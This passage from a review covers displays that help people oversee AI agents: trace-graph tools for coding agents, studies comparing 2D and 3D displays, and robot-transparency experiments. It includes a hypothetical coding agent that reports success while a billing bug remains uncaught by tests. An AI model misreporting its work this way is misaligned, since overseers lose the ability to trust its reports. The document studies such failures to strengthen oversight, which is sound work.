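The U in the last column is the Mann-Whitney statistic. It counts how many of the 100 possible pairs of ratings, one for each interface, favour the text, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0 means the best rating for the text was below the worst one for PolicyExplainer. The students clearly preferred PolicyExplainer. The test assumes that different people rated the two interfaces, whereas here the same students rated both, but the ratings are so far apart that a test for paired ratings would lead to the same conclusion.

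The evidence that they understood more is much weaker. In the 2022 version, Mishra and colleagues add that students who completed a trial told the experimenter how they interpreted the explanation, and all of them interpreted it correctly. This was true for both text and pictures, so measured understanding did not differ among completed trials. The difference was in how many students finished, as several gave up on the text halfway through because it was too long. Mishra and colleagues do not report how many trials were abandoned.

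Excluding the abandoned trials also distorts the times. Students averaged 39.7 seconds with PolicyExplainer and 97.8 with text for "Why?" questions, 58.5 and 86.9 for "Why not?", and 56.2 and 55.8 for "When?" The text averages would probably have been higher if everyone had persisted. Timing also stopped when students felt they had understood, which may have been before they actually did.

Interpreting an explanation correctly shows only that someone can read it. A student can correctly report that the taxi drives south in rows 1 and 2 without being able to predict its action in row 3. The study did not ask students to predict an action or find a faulty one. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the graphics, because PolicyExplainer's answers were shorter too and users could consult its other panels. A short text with the same rules might have worked as well.

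The students then explored all three tasks freely for ten minutes. All ten found StackBot the most interesting, because the robot's behaviour surprised them. Nine gave the top rating to the pictures of individual states, but only three gave it to the dot overview of the whole policy. Two asked for a tutorial.

Three researchers who study HIV and vaccines spent several weeks reviewing the system, mostly with an agent that recommends HIV drugs. Because cell counts and virus levels vary continuously, the task has no natural list of states, so Mishra and colleagues extracted the 568 most important states that the agent encountered. A member of the team operated the interface while each researcher decided what to look at. This arrangement shows how an expert reasons, but is a poor test of whether the expert could use the system alone.

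All three found the interface easy to understand and interpreted its explanations correctly. Two thought the questions helped them consider alternatives. One noticed that dots of the same colour formed clusters, and inferred that the agent gives similar patients the same drugs. The panel supports this inference, but an agent that consistently gave similar patients the wrong drugs would produce the same clusters. One researcher wanted to see the agent's confidence instead of Q-values, and another asked for more annotations for people who don't know computer science. Neither request was among the four requirements from the first consultation.

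### Turning a text trace into a graph

PolicyExplainer needs a list of states with features people can read, and language-model agents have no such list. Three tools from 2026 turn these agents' text traces into graphs of linked nodes. Much of this work is data transformation in the reference model's terms, because drawing a graph first requires defining what counts as a node.

AgentTrails focuses on provenance, meaning where each piece of data came from. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentTrails* that neighbouring log entries may be unrelated, while a late step may depend on a file from the beginning. Their graph has nodes for tool calls, such as database queries, and for the data those calls take in and produce. The program links an output to a later call if the call explicitly mentions the output's filename, web address or other identifier. It treats weaker evidence,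 such as a shared search term, as a candidate link. A language model may then propose changes to the graph, and the program rejects any that would break the order of events. Users can see which links rest on exact evidence and which are guesses.

AgentTrails can also combine several runs of the same task. It scores the similarity of two tool calls by five features: the tool's name, the structure of its inputs and outputs, its surroundings in the graph, the origin of its data, and keywords. The score is a weighted sum:

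S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄ + w₅s₅

Each s is a similarity between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. The program groups similar calls and draws each group as one node. Suppose two calls use the same tool in the same way but for different purposes, with similarities of 1, 1, 0.2, 0 and 0.3. With equal weights, the score is 0.5. If the first two features have weights of 0.35 each and the others 0.1 each, the score is 0.75. A program that merged calls scoring above 0.6 would keep these two apart with equal weights but merge them with the unequal ones, so the choice of weights could determine whether an overseer comparing two runs sees a difference. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a principled way to set the weights.

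Graphectory Viewer is designed for coding agents and focuses on the phases of their work. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced its graph format in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*. Each distinct action is a node, so when the agent repeats an action exactly, the path loops back to the same node. Fixed rules assign actions to one of three phases (finding the fault, changing the code, or validating the change) or to a general category. The same command can belong to different phases. For example, running the tests counts as finding the fault before the agent has changed the code, and as validation afterwards.

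Liu and colleagues show why this is useful with two runs in which different language models repaired the same fault in Django, a web framework. The models made nearly the same change, so someone who looked only at the results would consider the runs equally careful. But one run ended with a test of the repair, while the other went straight from changing the code to submitting it.

*Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) turns the format into an interactive display. Colours mark the phases, and clicking on a node opens the full text of the steps behind it. A Sankey diagram summarises the phases of many runs, with wider bands where more runs take the same route. Across 3,973 runs, the raw logs average 35,664 lines and the graphs about 35 nodes. Merging repeated actions shrinks the graphs by only about 15% on average, so most of the reduction comes from hiding text until someone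 clicks on a node.

*TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of the agent's reasoning by dividing each step into a thought, an action and a result, with a node for each. Labels on the links describe how the nodes relate. If a test fails and the agent's next thought is that it has fixed the fault, the label is "misinterpretation". Users can show only certain families of labels, such as repetitions or contradictions, and can switch to a compact view with one node per step.

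People have to add these labels by hand. The labels come from *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, in which Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) labelled about 14,000 pairs of thoughts, actions and results in 120 runs. They labelled one relation within each step and four between each step and the next, so a run of n steps needs 5n − 4 labels, or 196 for 40 steps. They left out relations between distant steps because these are harder to label consistently.

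### One coding run in three graphs

The hypothetical agent that repairs the invoice function illustrates what each design preserves. The agent reads the billing code and then the company's rules, which state that an invoice dated on the last day of a month is due on the last day of the next month. It edits the code and runs the tests, and one fails. It edits the code again, the tests pass, and it reports success. However, the function still has the end-of-month error, which the tests don't catch.

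In Graphectory Viewer, this looks like good work. The agent found the fault, changed the code, validated it, and repeated the last two steps after a failure. The viewer colours the second test run as validation because it came after an edit, whether or not the tests cover the end of the month.

AgentTrails would link the billing code to both edits. If the edits repeat nothing from the company's rules, the graph has no link between them and the rules file. An overseer who knows that this file matters might notice the missing link. But the graph would look the same if the agent had read a rule and applied it correctly without quoting it.

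In TraceView, someone labelling the run would compare the company's rules with the agent's next thought and might choose "no influence". The graph would then show where the agent went wrong, but only because the person had already found the problem by reading the text. If the agent ignored the rules and returned to them three steps later, the graph would have no link showing that.

| | AgentTrails | Graphectory Viewer | TraceView |
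|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps as nodes | Tool calls and their data | Distinct actions | Thoughts, actions and results |
| Keeps as links | Use of earlier data, even from much earlier steps | Order of actions | Labelled relations within a step or between neighbouring steps |
| Merges | Similar tool calls from different runs | Identical actions in one run; consecutive steps of one phase in the Sankey diagram | The three parts of a step, in the compact view |
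| Leaves out of the graph | Reasoning that leaves no mark in a tool call | Reasoning, except for its length, and the use of data | Relations between distant steps |

All three tools keep the text behind the nodes available, so an overseer can check a suspicion against it. The graph mainly affects which problems the overseer suspects. Graphectory Viewer is the better starting point for an overseer worried that an agent tests too little, while one who wants to know which dataset a figure came from needs AgentTrails.

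### What a few users can establish

All three tools work on real traces, which is a useful result for a log of 35,000 lines. Wu and colleagues have only demonstrated AgentTrails, on a physics calculation and on several runs of an agent that analyses genetic data. In the genetic example, the run with the highest score took a direct path, and the lower-scoring runs made detours. They have not published a user study and still lack an established benchmark for whether the program finds the right links, though they have begun to build one by marking 234 links in 10 runs by hand. *Atlas* (2026), a related system, uses such links to connect several views of a run.

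Five computer science researchers tried TraceView and rated it in a survey on a scale from 1 to 5. The median rating was 5 for whether it was more efficient than raw logs, but this was only their impression, because the study included no task with raw logs. The median was 4 for whether they could interpret the graph without guessing, with ratings from 1 to 5. Their comments explain some of the low ratings. Nodes had names like "T0" and "A0" instead of short summaries, and the meaning of some diagonal links was unclear. Sajadi and colleagues could act on these comments without knowing how common the problems are. If a label confuses 30% of users, there is an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) that it will confuse at least one of five.

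Jyu and colleagues gave five people ten minutes with each of two viewers to find runs with certain properties, such as a command repeated at least 20 times. Participants gave 2 correct answers out of 25 with a plain command-line viewer and 21 out of 25 with Graphectory Viewer. The difference is very large, but everyone used the command-line viewer first, so they had already practised the tasks when they used Graphectory Viewer. Jyu and colleagues also warn that the tasks may favour visual search. One task was to find a thought longer than 700 characters, and Graphectory Viewer shows the length of a thought by the size of an arrowhead. The tasks only required finding facts in a record, not judging whether the agent had done its work properly.

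*Graph of Trace* (2026), which draws the work of scientific agents as a graph, offers similar evidence. In expert ratings from seven cases, usability averaged about 4.3 for the graph and 2.5 for raw logs and code. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) goes further by recording how accurately and quickly 20 people answered questions about traces.

Small trials are much less suited to estimating how often people catch errors. Suppose ten people each check 20 runs, 4 of which are wrong, and a new display raises the share of errors they catch from 40% to 50%. Together they would catch 20 of the 40 errors instead of 16, a difference that one unusually attentive person could produce. A study of this size could not reliably detect the improvement, even though it would matter in practice.

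The students in the PolicyExplainer study reported more trust in the taxi, but it had learned its task properly, so the rating does not show whether they would have trusted a badly trained taxi less. Adding participants would not fix this if the agent always behaved well. The decision tree would reproduce a bad policy as closely as a good one, and its rules could be just as short and easy to read. To find out whether the display improves judgement, the experimenters would have had to include faulty taxis as well as good ones and count how many of each the students rejected.

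## Perception experiments: flat, three-dimensional and immersive displays

The maps of the taxi's policy were flat, or 2D, with one shade for each cell. A designer could instead stand a bar on each cell, with taller bars for higher expected rewards, and show the grid at an angle. This would be a 3D display, which simulates depth on an ordinary screen or in a headset. An immersive display is a 3D display in virtual or augmented reality that responds to the viewer's movements.

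Many people find 3D displays attractive. In *Human factors of 3-D perspective displays for command and control*, Smallman, St. John and Cowen (2002) review experiments for the US Navy, whose users consistently preferred 3D displays, but warn that users do not always want what is best for them. Researchers have therefore measured how quickly and accurately people read each kind of display. Most of these experiments use blocks, terrain or networks instead of agents, so they do not test whether people judge an agent well.

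### Why depth on a screen is ambiguous

A picture of a scene records the direction of each point from the viewer, but not its distance. If the screen is one unit from the viewer's eye, the projected height p of an upright object depends on its real height h and its distance d:

p = h / d

Suppose one cell of the taxi's grid has a bar 10 units high at a distance of 20, and another has a bar 12 units high at a distance of 24. Both have the same projected height, 0.5. An overseer who thinks the bars are equally far away will conclude that the taxi expects the same reward in both cells. One who realises that the second bar is further away, but judges its distance as 22 instead of 24, will read its height as 11. Lines on the floor help, because the overseer can see which cell each bar stands on, but they then have to work out the height instead of seeing it. On a flat chart with a common scale,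 the overseer can see that the 12 is further along than the 10. Cleveland and McGill ranked this kind of judgement as the most accurate.

As Smallman and colleagues explain, every picture is ambiguous along the line of sight. From directly above, the line of sight is vertical, so a map loses height but keeps both ground dimensions. 3D displays usually show a scene from 25 to 45 degrees above the ground, which leaves all three dimensions somewhat uncertain. A simplified calculation that ignores perspective shows how they mix. Seen from an angle θ above the ground, a point at distance y into the scene and height z appears at this position up the screen:

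s = y sin θ + z cos θ

At 90 degrees, s = y, so height has no effect. At 30 degrees, s = 0.5y + 0.87z, so moving a point 1 unit further back has the same effect on s as raising it by 0.58 units.

People do not fully correct for this compression. In an experiment by Smallman and colleagues, participants adjusted ten posts scattered across a scene until they seemed as long as a reference post. Participants underestimated how much the picture compressed distances into the scene and overestimated how much it compressed heights. They would therefore tend to see the taxi's grid as shallower than it is, and its bars as taller. Participants matched lengths correctly in both ground dimensions only when they viewed the scene from directly above.

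*Path Tracing in 2D, 3D, and Physicalized Networks* (McGuffin, Servera and Forest, 2022) lists other problems with 3D displays, including hidden objects, awkward navigation and text that is hard to read. On the taxi's grid, short bars mark the cells where the agent expects the least reward. Tall bars at the front hide short ones at the back, so the overseer could easily miss these cells. Turning the grid uncovers the hidden bars, but this takes time, and the overseer has to remember the earlier view to compare the two.

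Depth also has advantages. It provides an extra channel for data. On the taxi's grid, hue could show the action and bar height could show the criticality, so a cell with an odd action and high criticality would stand out on a single map. A 3D view can also show the shape of a whole scene at once, whereas someone with a plan, a front view and a side view has to combine them mentally.

Some depth cues reduce the ambiguity. If the viewer moves 1 unit sideways, the bar at distance 20 shifts by 1/20 = 0.05 and the bar at distance 24 by 1/24 = 0.042, so the nearer bar moves more. Stereo vision uses the same effect, with each eye providing a different viewpoint. A still picture on an ordinary screen provides neither motion nor stereo cues. According to Smallman and colleagues, such displays may have only three of the ten cues available to normal vision: objects hiding each other, perspective and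 shading. Adding texture or haze makes a scene look more realistic without helping people locate things.

### Shape and position

Earlier comparisons of 2D and 3D displays had given mixed results. St. John, Cowen and colleagues (2001), in *The Use of 2D and 3D Displays for Shape-Understanding versus Relative-Position Tasks*, proposed that which display works better depends on the task. They expected 3D views to help people understand shapes, because a single view combines all three dimensions. They expected 2D views to work better for judging relative positions precisely, because 3D views distort distances and angles.

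Participants saw simple block shapes, either in one perspective view or in a set of flat views. They were faster and more accurate with the perspective view when identifying and mentally rotating the blocks, and with the flat views when judging directions and distances with the same blocks.

The group found a similar pattern with a 7-by-9-mile piece of terrain. Participants were faster with 3D views when picking the picture that matched the view from a point on the ground, or deciding whether hills blocked the line of sight between two points. They were more accurate with flat contour maps when deciding which of two points was higher. The review by Smallman and colleagues gives the direction of these differences but no scores or sample sizes, so a designer cannot tell from it how much slower or less accurate people would be with the wrong display.

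A more realistic task required both kinds of judgement: participants had to place a chain of antennas across hilly terrain while keeping them out of the enemy's sight. They did better with the 2D view, which Smallman and colleagues attribute to the time spent on precise placement. When participants only had to choose the most promising of three routes, they were much faster with the 3D view. Smallman and colleagues therefore recommend using a 3D view to get one's bearings and then switching to a 2D view for detailed work. Participants did best with both views side by side, though the advantage was small.

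Someone overseeing the warehouse robot faces the same mixture of tasks. They need to understand the layout to see that the robot has gone round the far side of some shelving, and to judge position precisely to tell whether it passed 10 or 20 centimetres from a shelf.

Flat views are not always better for judging position, however. Tory, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2006), in *Visualization Task Performance with 2D, 3D, and Combination Displays*, asked 40 students to estimate the height of a ball above an uneven block. The students chose from five heights between 0 and 2 units, and each of them used one of five displays:

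- three flat views, from the top, the front and the right
- 3D views from different angles, as in the experiment by St. John and colleagues
- one 3D view in which the ball cast a shadow directly below it
- a 3D view with the flat views next to it
- a 3D view with the flat views close around it, in the same scene

Students with the shadow view were significantly faster than everyone else, but got 36 of their 160 answers wrong. Thirty-four of these errors were only half a unit, the smallest possible. The shadow showed them which part of the block was under the ball, but they slightly misjudged the gap. Students with the side-by-side display made significantly fewer errors than those with either of the pure 3D displays. They also made fewer than those with only flat views, though this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

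The flat views and the 3D views from different angles were both slow and error-prone. Both required students to work out how several pictures fitted together. Students with flat views improved much more with practice than the others, so experienced users might do well with flat views. Only eight students used each display, and Tory and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed some differences or confused them with differences in spatial ability.

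In a second task, the same students tilted a plane until it cut a ring in half, like a bagel, and then estimated their own error in degrees. Their errors were significantly larger with a plain 3D view than with flat views or the side-by-side display. This difference disappeared in trials that happened to show the ring from the side. Students with the 3D view also underestimated their errors, while those with the flat views or the side-by-side display overestimated theirs. An overseer who overestimates an error may waste time on further checks, but one who underestimates it may see no reason to check at all.

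### Tracing connections in a network

The case against 3D seems stronger for abstract data, which have no shape for a 3D view to reveal. McGuffin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were faster with flat bar charts on a screen than with 3D ones, even when the 3D charts were physical models they could touch.

Networks, such as AgentTrails's graph of tool calls and data, may be an exception. When links cross in a flat drawing, a reader can follow the wrong one. In a 3D layout, links that cross from one viewpoint separate when the viewer moves. In 2008, Ware and Mitchell gave people five seconds to decide whether two nodes were two or three links apart. People made the fewest errors with a rotating 3D layout shown in stereo, and the most with a flat layout or a 3D layout without stereo.

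McGuffin and colleagues tested whether this advantage would hold against a better flat version that people could interact with. Thirty-four people viewed networks of 70 nodes and 140 links in a virtual-reality headset, in flat and 3D layouts. They moved and turned each network with a hand-held controller and reported how many links, from 1 to 5, separated two marked nodes. In the flat version, a program bent the links around the nodes to reduce clutter. In half the conditions, people could also point at a node with a mouse to highlight its links.

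People made fewer errors with the 3D layout (p < 0.0000005), as McGuffin and colleagues had predicted in their preregistered plan. The evidence that highlighting reduced errors was much weaker (p < 0.09), and highlighting seemed to help only with the flat layout. Seventeen people liked the plain 3D layout best, and 19 liked the plain flat layout least.

Everyone wore the same headset throughout, so a difference in equipment does not explain the result. But the result does not show how well people would do with the best possible flat layout, because the program placed the nodes in three dimensions and then flattened them instead of looking for the best arrangement in two. Paths were also straighter in the 3D layout, where their length averaged 1.40 times the direct distance between their ends, compared with 1.51 times in the flat layout. Straighter paths may be easier to follow, so some of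 the advantage could come from the arrangement of the nodes rather than from stereo and movement cues.

In a smaller study, 12 people traced paths between two nodes in virtual networks and in 3D-printed ones, where an augmented-reality headset marked the nodes. McGuffin and colleagues found no evidence of a difference in errors, but a study this small could easily miss one, and the two versions used different headsets. All 12 people preferred the virtual networks, mainly because of technical problems with the printed version, such as markers that were 2 to 3 centimetres off. But with the printed networks, they often kept a fingertip on one node while they looked for the next. A designer could offer the same help on a screen by letting people mark nodes.

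Huang, Pfister and Yang (2023), in *Is Embodied Interaction Beneficial?*, also compared 3D layouts with and without a headset. Twenty students used networks in four set-ups: flat on a screen with a mouse, 3D on a screen with a mouse, 3D on a screen with a trackball, and 3D in a headset with hand controllers. They looked for nodes linked to both of two marked nodes, counted the triangles in a small network, and found the nodes missing from one of two networks shown side by side.

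With the mouse, neither accuracy nor time differed significantly between the flat and the 3D network in any task. Students found the shared neighbours correctly in 62.5% of trials with the flat network and 82.5% with the 3D one. For triangles, the figures were 17.5% and 32.5%. These gaps are fairly large, but each percentage comes from only 40 answers, two from each student, so the study may have been too small to confirm a real advantage. The students ranked the 3D version as more effective and more attractive, and found the flat one more frustrating in both of these tasks.

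In the headset, students counted the triangles correctly in 62.5% of trials, significantly more often than when they used a mouse with either network. But they took 87 seconds on average to find shared neighbours, compared with 63 for the flat network. They needed 277 seconds to compare two networks, significantly longer than with any other set-up.

The headset added stereo vision, head movement and hand controllers at once, so the result for triangles does not show which of them helped. With the trackball and an ordinary screen, students reached 57.5%, which suggests that easier rotation could explain much of the gain. McGuffin and colleagues found that people changed their view mostly by turning the network by hand and only a little by moving their head. They think people might benefit from turning a 3D network by hand even without a headset.

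These results may not apply to an agent's execution trace. The networks in both studies came from computer programs and had no natural order, whereas the steps in a trace are ordered in time, so a flat graph can show time on its horizontal axis. The graphs in Graphectory Viewer are also fairly small. A 3D layout would be more useful for a tangled graph with hundreds of links, if an overseer wanted to follow a figure in a report back to the file it came from. A headset is probably a poor choice for comparing two runs of the same agent.

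### A robot's policy in virtual reality

A headset can also show what influences an agent in the place where the agent acts, as in *Immersive Explainability* (de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues, 2025). A simulated robot drives towards a goal among furniture and other obstacles. It senses these obstacles with lidar, which measures distances with beams of light. A neural network trained by trial and error receives the shortest distance in each of 15 directions and the goal's position, then sets the robot's forward speed and rate of turn.

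To estimate how much each direction matters, de Heuvel and colleagues calculate how strongly the speed responds to a small change in the measured distance:

gᵢ = ∂v / ∂Lᵢ

Here v is the forward speed and Lᵢ is the distance in direction i. They ignore the sign of each result and rescale the 15 values so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. Each obstacle gets the highest value among the beams that hit it, and the headset shows this value as the thickness of a white outline around the obstacle. The headset can also show the beams themselves, which change from green to red when they hit something.

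Twenty-four people each watched 48 scenes: 12 with outlines, 12 with beams, 12 with both and 12 with neither. In each scene, the robot drove for three seconds and stopped, and any outlines or beams remained visible for one more second. Participants then ranked five obstacles by their importance to the robot.

De Heuvel and colleagues compared each ranking with the order of the calculated values using Kendall's τ. Five obstacles form ten pairs, so if there are no ties, τ is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by ten. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0.

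The mean was 0.52 with outlines and 0.42 without them (p < 0.001). If there were no ties, these means would correspond to 7.6 and 7.1 pairs in the right order, a difference of one pair for every two scenes. The beams had no significant effect on the rankings.

This gain is small, given that the outlines displayed the values that determined the correct order. De Heuvel and colleagues acknowledge that they expected a benefit for this reason. The task mainly tests whether people can read the thickness of the outlines, not whether they can predict where the robot will go. Participants also did fairly well without outlines, perhaps because they assumed that obstacles close to the robot or in its path mattered most.

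Participants also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well they could perceive, understand and predict what the robot was doing. The mean rating was 4.6 with neither aid, 5.5 with outlines, 5.5 with beams and 5.6 with both. The beams made people feel that they understood the robot better, but did not significantly improve their rankings. Neither aid had a significant effect on whether participants said they could judge how far to trust the robot.

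All four conditions used the headset, so the experiment compares different amounts of information and cannot show whether depth helped. The outlines would also fit on a floor plan, and the paper contains plans showing the robot, the obstacles and the coloured beams from above. To isolate the effect of depth, researchers could give some people the plan and others the headset, each with and without outlines, and ask everyone which way the robot will turn next. If the outlines helped equally in both, the benefit would come from the explanation, and a plan on a cheaper screen might be enough.

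The outlines also leave out information that an overseer might need. Rescaling always gives the most influential direction a score of 1, even if nothing nearby has much influence, so values of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 produce the same outlines as 2, 1 and 0. All the values concern forward speed, so an obstacle that makes the robot turn without slowing down could have a thin outline.

*Feasibility of Interactive 3D Map for Remote Sighted Assistance* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2022) has a similar problem with its baseline. It tested remote guides, who help people with visual impairments find their way by watching the video from their phones. Thirteen guides directed a blindfolded volunteer around a university building. They were significantly faster with a 3D map than with a 2D one, and reported a lower mental workload. But the guides could zoom and turn the 3D map, which also showed the volunteer's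 current position, while the 2D map was static. A 2D map that showed the volunteer's current position might have helped them just as much.

### Matching the display to the data and the task

The choice of display depends on whether the data already have a layout in space and whether the overseer needs a general impression or a precise value.

| Data | Overseer's task | Display to try first | Evidence |
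|---|---|---|---|
| A robot's surroundings | Understand the shape and general layout | 3D | St. John and colleagues found this with blocks and terrain |
| A robot's surroundings | Judge distances, heights or gaps | 2D, or 2D and 3D together | Flat views helped St. John's participants; combined views helped those of Tory and colleagues |
| Q-values and other quantities | Compare values | 2D, on a common scale | The geometry of projection and the experiment with bar charts |
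| A tangled network | Trace a connection | 3D that the user can turn, preferably in stereo | Fewer errors in the study by McGuffin and colleagues |
| Two networks | Find the differences | An ordinary screen | Students of Huang and colleagues were slowest in a headset |

None of these experiments measured whether people caught an agent's mistakes, so the table is a starting point for tests with real overseers.

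The case for 3D may be stronger than older results suggest. St. John and colleagues used still pictures on ordinary screens, as did Tory and colleagues in their ball task. Modern headsets add stereo vision and let people look around an obstacle. This removes some of the ambiguity, though Smallman and colleagues point out that people misjudge depth even in ordinary vision.

Chen, Gaither and colleagues (2018), in *Cost-benefit Analysis of Visualization in Virtual Environments*, offer a theoretical reason why immersion suits some data better than others. They consider how far a display condenses the data, how easily people could misinterpret the result, and how much it costs. They argue that feeling present in a scene can reduce misinterpretation when people have to relate what they see to a real place, because they can draw on memory and experience. For analysis, they consider it often a disadvantage,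 especially when people cannot easily learn how the virtual objects correspond to the data. By this reasoning, someone who knows the warehouse might benefit from standing in a virtual copy of the aisle where the robot stopped, but would gain little from walking among Q-values, which have no familiar place.

Designers can combine flat and three-dimensional displays. *A Survey of Designs for Combined 2D+3D Visual Representations* (Hong, Hnatyshyn and colleagues, 2024) covers 105 papers in which researchers linked the two. In some designs, each view adds information that the other lacks. In others, the flat view is a simplified version of the 3D one, such as a slice or a projection. In still others, people use one view to control the other.

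For the warehouse robot, a 3D view could show the aisles, the pallet and the route, while a flat chart next to it shows the Q-values, 6 for the left aisle and 5.6 for the right. If the designer drew these values as bars in the 3D scene, the 5.6 bar at a distance of 18.5 would look slightly taller than the 6 bar at a distance of 20. The overseer could then conclude that the robot had taken the worse option.

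Linked views only help if people can tell which parts correspond. Smallman and colleagues suspect that their side-by-side display had only a small advantage because people had to reorient themselves whenever they switched views. They suggest showing the same landmarks in both. Tory and colleagues asked eight people, one of them an author of the paper, to draw a box around a flaw in a 3D scan of a tomato. Five preferred flat views placed close around the 3D view, and two preferred separate windows. Those who liked the closer arrangement found it easier to relate the views and had to move their eyes less. In the robot's display, the left aisle could have the same colour in the scene and the chart, and selecting it in one could highlight it in the other.

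## Controlled experiments with untrained observers of robots and learning agents

A museum visitor who comes across a robot usually has no training and has to guess what it is doing. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested whether a live display of a robot's priorities makes such guesses more accurate. Over the next few years, other researchers ran similar comparisons with programs that play video games. All these agents are much simpler than those of 2026, but the experiments scored participants' understanding and compared it with that of people who had a different display or none.

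### A robot that displays its priorities

R5 is a cheap robot on tracks that searches an area for people, as a robot might after a building collapse. Its plan has six drives, or possible goals, each with a priority and a condition that triggers it. The table lists them from highest to lowest priority.

| Drive | Trigger | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Enough time has passed and an obstacle is close, so that the robot won't sleep where someone could trip over it | Shuts down for a while to save its battery |
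| Protect Motors | The motors draw too much current | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | The robot is moving without scanning | Scans ahead for obstacles |
| Detect Human | A sensor picks up heat that could come from a person | Moves about and flashes coloured lights |
| Emergency Avoid | An obstacle is very close | Backs away and turns |
| Roam | The robot is awake | Drives around, avoiding obstacles |

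A drive can interrupt a lower-priority one. If R5 senses heat ahead while roaming, it starts flashing its lights to get any person there to move, because its sensor works better when they do. Someone who does not know this may not understand what the lights mean.

The program ABOD3 draws the robot's plan as a tree and lights up each part as the robot carries it out. Wortham and colleagues hid most of the lower branches, so people mainly saw the names of the six drives. The robot's planner reports each step as it runs, so the display shows the rules the robot actually uses. PolicyExplainer's decision tree, by contrast, only imitated a policy that the agent had learned in another way.

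In the online experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5 in a pen with a researcher and various objects. Twenty-two saw only the robot, and 23 saw the same footage with the ABOD3 display. Wortham and colleagues matched the two groups as closely as they could, giving priority to gender and the number of programmers. Matching balances only the characteristics that researchers measure, so one group could still have been more interested in robots.

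Afterwards, people described in their own words what the robot was trying to do, why its lights flashed and what the researcher was doing. Each answer scored 0 if wrong or missing, 1 if partly accurate and 2 if accurate, for a maximum total of 6. The mean total was 1.86 without the display and 3.39 with it (p = 0.0065).

One researcher marked all the answers without knowing who had seen the display. This kept the standard consistent, but a second marker would have shown how much the scores depended on one person's judgement. The marker may also have guessed some participants' groups from their wording, for instance if they repeated the phrase "detect human".

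A more serious problem is that the labels nearly gave away the answers. R5's task is to look for people, and one of the six names on the screen was "Detect Human". The higher scores show that people noticed the labels and connected them with what the robot was doing, but not that they could predict what R5 would do in a new situation.

Even with the labels, many people formed a poor mental model. Some participants with degrees in science or technology thought that the robot was mapping the room in three dimensions or looking for certain colours, and one wondered whether it was going to throw something into a bucket. Wortham and colleagues also asked why the robot stopped every so often. The expected answer was the Sleep drive, which lit up whenever the robot stood still with its lights off, but only one person who saw the display gave that answer. Some people thought the question was about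 the short pauses for scanning, so the researchers left it out of the scores.

### The same robot in a science centre

For the live experiment, R5 spent three days in a pen at a science centre in Bristol. Visitors watched it for at least three minutes and then answered the same questions on paper. A large monitor at the front of the pen showed the ABOD3 display during some periods and was off during others.

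| | Video only | Video with ABOD3 | Live robot only | Live robot with ABOD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 22 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
| Mean mental-model score | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Mean rating of its intelligence (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The gain in the live scores was again significant (p = 0.0013), but the maximum score is unclear. The paper gives it as 6, yet Wortham and colleagues now included the question about stopping, which they had reworded, and four questions worth 2 points each would make 8. A score of 3.52 would then be 44% of the maximum instead of 59%. The extra question does not explain the 1.63-point difference between the groups. Six people answered it correctly, and even if all six had seen the display, their 12 points would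 add only 0.44 to that group's mean.

Because the monitor was on or off for whole periods, different kinds of visitors may have come at different times. Those who saw the display were on average eight years younger. The researchers who interacted with the robot could also see whether the monitor was on, and may have behaved differently without meaning to. The video experiment avoids this second problem because both groups saw the same footage. The similar results make each experiment more convincing than it would be alone.

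People's opinions of their own understanding were a poor guide to their scores. Online, 68% of those without the display said they understood the robot's objective, although on average they earned less than a third of the points. The display nearly doubled the scores but hardly changed this percentage. In the science centre, however, the percentage rose significantly, from 50% to 89%.

Among the online viewers, 15 of the 23 who saw the display said the robot was thinking, compared with 8 of the 22 who did not see it. This difference is only just significant (p = 0.050), and the one in the science centre is not (p = 0.5). Wortham and colleagues had expected that people who saw how the robot worked would be less likely to describe it in human terms. They suggest that people assume it is easy to get around a room, and are surprised by how many steps the robot needs. The display did not significantly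 change people's ratings of the robot's intelligence in either experiment.

### Speech instead of a screen

In Wortham and Rogers (2017), *The Muttering Robot*, the robot announced its choices of behaviour aloud. People understood it significantly better than a silent robot, and the gain was comparable with that from the visual display. This suggests that people may benefit mainly from learning which drive is active, whether they see it or hear it.

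Speech probably works well here because R5 has only six drives. A picture is most useful when people would otherwise have to search through many items or remember them, and people can follow one phrase at a time without a chart. Reading the taxi's 3,000 Q-values aloud would be useless. Speech also leaves no record to look back at and does not show which drives have a higher priority than the current one.

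Wortham's 2018 doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds*, extended the research to larger and more international groups online. Both the display and the speech again made people's accounts of the robot significantly more accurate, but accuracy did not exceed 59% in any experiment. On video, a talking robot also made people much more confident that they understood it. Wortham suggests that talking robots might therefore deceive us more easily than silent ones. When he gave the robot a bee-like cover, people looked at the robot more closely and understood it better, but they paid less attention to its explanations, which then helped less.

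People may prefer a visual display even if speech informs them equally well. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), a study of robots that share control with a person, participants rated visual feedback as significantly more helpful than sound for understanding the robot's plan, and reported trusting the robot more with it. These ratings are opinions, and the earlier experiments with R5 show how far opinions can differ from measured understanding.

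The order in which people receive information also matters. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) describes an operator who meets a robot in a warehouse corridor and asks what it is doing. In the study, ten people read the robot's plan one action at a time and guessed its goal after each. When the program chose the most informative actions first, people identified the goal early. With another order they needed half the plan to do as well, and with a third they needed almost all of it. Every order eventually conveyed the same plan, so a robot that gives the most informative actions too late could still leave an operator guessing.

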